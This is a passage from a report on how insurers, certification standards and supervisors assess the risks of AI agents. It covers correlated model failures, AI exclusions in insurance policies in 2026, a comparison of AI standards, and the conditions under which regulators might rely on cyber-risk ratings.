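Now suppose that 800 of the customers use the same model. Their only risk is a faulty update, which happens in one year out of 50 and affects all of them at once. Each customer still has a 2 per cent chance of a claim, and the long-run average is still 20 claims a year. But the insurer gets about four claims in most years and about 804 in a year with a faulty update. Each customer's score would be the same in both cases.

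To avoid this, the insurer has to record which model, cloud provider and outside tools each customer depends on, and add these up across customers. Scans can often identify the cloud provider from an internet address, but they rarely identify the model. Trout and colleagues find that three cloud companies provide roughly 60 per cent of the computing that agents run on, and that three model providers hold an even larger share of their market. They add that many developers keep a second provider ready, which makes a complete failure less likely. A backup helps less if the first model keeps running but makes unnoticed errors, such as approving the wrong refunds.

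Insurers currently reduce this risk by setting low policy limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. This exclusion is hard to apply. If the shop's agent pays 300 refunds twice, the cause could be the model or the shop's instructions. An investigator might find out by rerunning the conversations on the model without those instructions, but only if the shop has kept the logs.

### Exclusions and specialist cover in 2026

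Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in policies that don't mention it. Insurers are now deciding, one type of policy at a time, whether to keep covering that risk.

General liability insurers have moved furthest towards excluding AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), they exclude different combinations of bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Their definition of generative AI is broad enough to include agents. But the shoe shop's most likely accident is a mistaken refund, which is a purely financial loss, so these exclusions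 would matter little in that case.

The insurer Berkley has a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. It removes coverage for claims arising from the use or development of AI, and even from a company's policies on AI. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a finding by the broker Willis that professional liability insurers moved during 2025 from not mentioning AI to either covering it explicitly or excluding it absolutely.

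CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of these requests by April. Insurers with approval may not be using the exclusions, however. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

Cyber insurers have mostly continued to cover AI-related losses. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that they are generally clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions, though some are discussing exclusions for cases where a single model fails at many companies at once. The hard cases are losses without an attacker. For example, a company might give an agent network access to repair security flaws, and the agent might then expose customers'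 data while using permissions it was meant to have.

Some insurers sell separate policies for these cases. Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* describes a joint product in which the insurer Chaucer covers breaches and system failures, while a separate policy from Armilla covers an agent's actions when no cyber event has occurred. The first policy might pay if a thief tricks the shop's agent into sending €20,000, and the second might pay if the agent misreads its instructions and overpays by the same amount. External ratings are much better suited to the first case, because they measure how open a company is to attack.

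Insurers disagree about how new the risk is. QBE's head of cyber told Reuters that AI is a "risk amplifier" rather than a fundamentally new cyber risk. If so, existing security measurements would be useful. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) includes an interview with Erin Kenneally, who says that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Kenneally's company aims to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, and the figure depends heavily on what counts as an AI incident. If it is even roughly right for agents, a score based on patches and certificates would be a poor basis for setting premiums.

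Specialist cover is growing from a small base. Armilla AI (2026) raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January, and CSIS puts the highest specialist limits at $25 million to $50 million. In November, the insurer Cowbell introduced an agent policy for small and medium-sized companies (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026). The start-up Harbor plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block harmful actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million*, 2026). An insurer that monitors agents this closely would have little need for an outside rating.

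CSIS considers the lack of information the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. Insurers can't see which models their clients use, how the clients manage them, or whether the clients have the controls they claim. An external rating gives insurers very little of this information.

### Certificates for agents

A certificate could supply some of the missing information, because an auditor checks the controls and the client can show the result to every insurer and buyer. Trout and colleagues compare two standards that offer certificates for AI in general or for AI security, a voluntary US government framework, and AIUC-1, a standard written mainly for agents.

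| | ISO 42001 | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | International Organization for Standardization | US standards institute | Cloud Security Alliance | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company |
| Main subject | Managing any machine-learning system | Risks of any machine-learning system | Security of systems built on language models | Companies' use of agents |
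| Certificate | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Required test results | None set | None set | None set | Set levels, tested quarterly |
| Revised | Every few years | Every few years | Unknown | Quarterly |

The differences are clearest for a specific fault, such as an agent inventing a refund policy. ISO 42001 requires the organisation to define how it will check its system, but does not mention invented answers. The NIST framework names the problem and recommends safeguards. STAR for AI has a general control for invalid outputs. AIUC-1 prescribes particular safeguards, such as filters that check answers against source documents, and requires the agent to pass third-party tests.

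Test results probably predict incidents better than a list of safeguards does, because they show how well the safeguards work. Frequent revision also suits agents better, but it means an AIUC-1 certificate from March may not mean the same as one from September. AIUC-1 is more burdensome, and it has no controls for the cloud or model providers behind the agent, so 800 certified customers could still depend on one faulty model.

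Three of the paper's authors, including Trout, work for the company that issues AIUC-1. They disclose this and say they applied the same criteria to each standard's published text. Readers can easily check the table's facts against those texts, but comparing texts can't show whether certified agents have fewer incidents.

AIUC combines its standard with audits and insurance, and Fortune (2025) reports that its prices reflect how safe the system is. If AIUC bears part of the claims, a lenient standard will cost it money. That gives it a better incentive than an auditor has when the client pays for the certificate and someone else pays for the accident. However, AIUC also wants to sell certificates, which is a reason to be lenient. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it partnered with the AICPA, the main American accountants' body,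 to offer a certification of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to reward any robust standard, and governments to consider recognising private standards in guidance and purchasing rules. Their precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 because of the fire risks of electrical equipment. Its tests later became part of building codes. They also warn that lawmakers could lock in a standard that is premature, easily gamed or unrelated to risk.

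A certificate shows only that an agent meets a minimum standard. A certified agent that trades shares is much more dangerous than one that summarises documents. Trout and colleagues therefore also imagine a composite score for agents, based on how current the safeguards are, how good the monitoring is, how the agent performed under stress and how well the organisation is run. A rater would need the organisation's cooperation to assess most of these.

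### Oversight: whom to inspect and whom to punish

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires more than a score can provide. As Hanad and colleagues note, these firms must continuously monitor the risk from their technology suppliers, and a daily external rating is a cheap way to do part of that. But a firm remains responsible for its own compliance when it buys in a service, and its contracts for critical or important functions must include rights to access, inspect and audit the supplier.

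A bank that bought an agent to handle refunds on card payments might learn from a rating that the supplier had stopped patching its servers. The bank would need to use its audit rights to find out whether the agent could send money to any account in the world.

A supervisor could use scores in a similar way, to choose whom to inspect. Suppose it oversees 10,000 firms, 100 of which will have an incident in the coming year, and can inspect 200. It would reach about two of the 100 if it picked firms at random, and about 17 if it picked from the 1,080 that Liu and colleagues' classifier would flag. The other 183 inspections would inconvenience firms that wouldn't have had an incident, but the inconvenience would end with the inspection. The supervisor should reserve some inspections for unflagged firms, because otherwise a firm could escape inspection by learning to avoid the flag.

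If the same classifier were used as a legal threshold, the supervisor would penalise all 1,080 flagged firms, including 990 that wouldn't have had an incident. The ten firms that the classifier missed could cite their scores as proof of good security. A threshold also gives every firm near it a strong reason to game the score. Lawmakers have already had to remove credit ratings from many financial rules.

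Relative grades are especially unsuitable for a legal threshold. A law that banned payment agents at companies that Bitsight grades F for patching would always exclude the bottom fifth of rated companies, even if all of them had become much safer.

Private assessments can have an official role without relying on scans. CSIS recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems against auditable standards. Trout and colleagues describe a version in which the law presumes that the developer or user of a product that passes such an audit took reasonable care, and the government can revoke a verifier's licence. American insurers use a gentler model for building codes. They grade how well each community enforces its code, using more than 1,200 pieces of data. Property insurance prices reflect the grade, so a low grade raises a town's premiums but doesn't mean the town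 has broken the law.

#### The Chamber of Commerce principles as conditions

The rating industry already has principles that a supervisor could build on. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce published them in June 2017, after rated companies complained that they couldn't tell how raters reached their scores. JPMorgan's security chief made that complaint in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Firms Issue Principles for Cyber Risk Ratings Used by Insurers* (2017). JPMorgan, Bitsight and SecurityScorecard are among the more than 40 organisations that support the principles.

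The principles are voluntary and were written for commercial use. The table lists what each principle requires and what a supervisor could add before relying on a score.

| Principle | What raters should do | A possible condition for official use |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain their methods and data well enough for others to understand a rating | Give the supervisor the full method in confidence |
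| Disputes | Let companies challenge a rating, and mark it as disputed until the matter is settled | Set a deadline, and suspend any penalty in the meantime |
| Validation | Base ratings on data or label them as expert opinion, and show how the model has performed | Have an outsider test the scores against later incidents |
| Model governance | Give customers notice before changing the method | Recheck every official cut-off after a change |
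| Independence | Keep commercial agreements from directly affecting a rating | Rule out indirect effects and publish who pays the rater |
| Confidentiality | Protect what companies disclose in a dispute, and not publicise individual ratings | Let a penalised company see all the evidence against it |

Validation would be the hardest condition for an agent rating to meet. Under the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wording, a rater can validate its model with its own study, and may publish an expert's guess if it discloses that it is one. That is acceptable when the score only prompts a phone call. A supervisor that wanted to penalise a company based on its score would need a test like the one with 4,000 insured clients, repeated as agents change, and would have to know the false positive rate for similar companies.

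The rule on disputes matters most for small companies. It gives a company the right to challenge its rating whether or not it is the rater's customer, but sets no deadline for resolving the challenge. If a wrong score took two months to correct, a bank would be inconvenienced, but the shoe shop could lose its payment provider.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out that a sudden change in a rater's method can also upset the risk models of everyone who uses the ratings. If the law required a score of 80 and the rater then changed its weights, a company could drop from 82 to 78 overnight with no change to its systems. The supervisor would have to work out whether the company had become more dangerous or the rater had only changed its formula.
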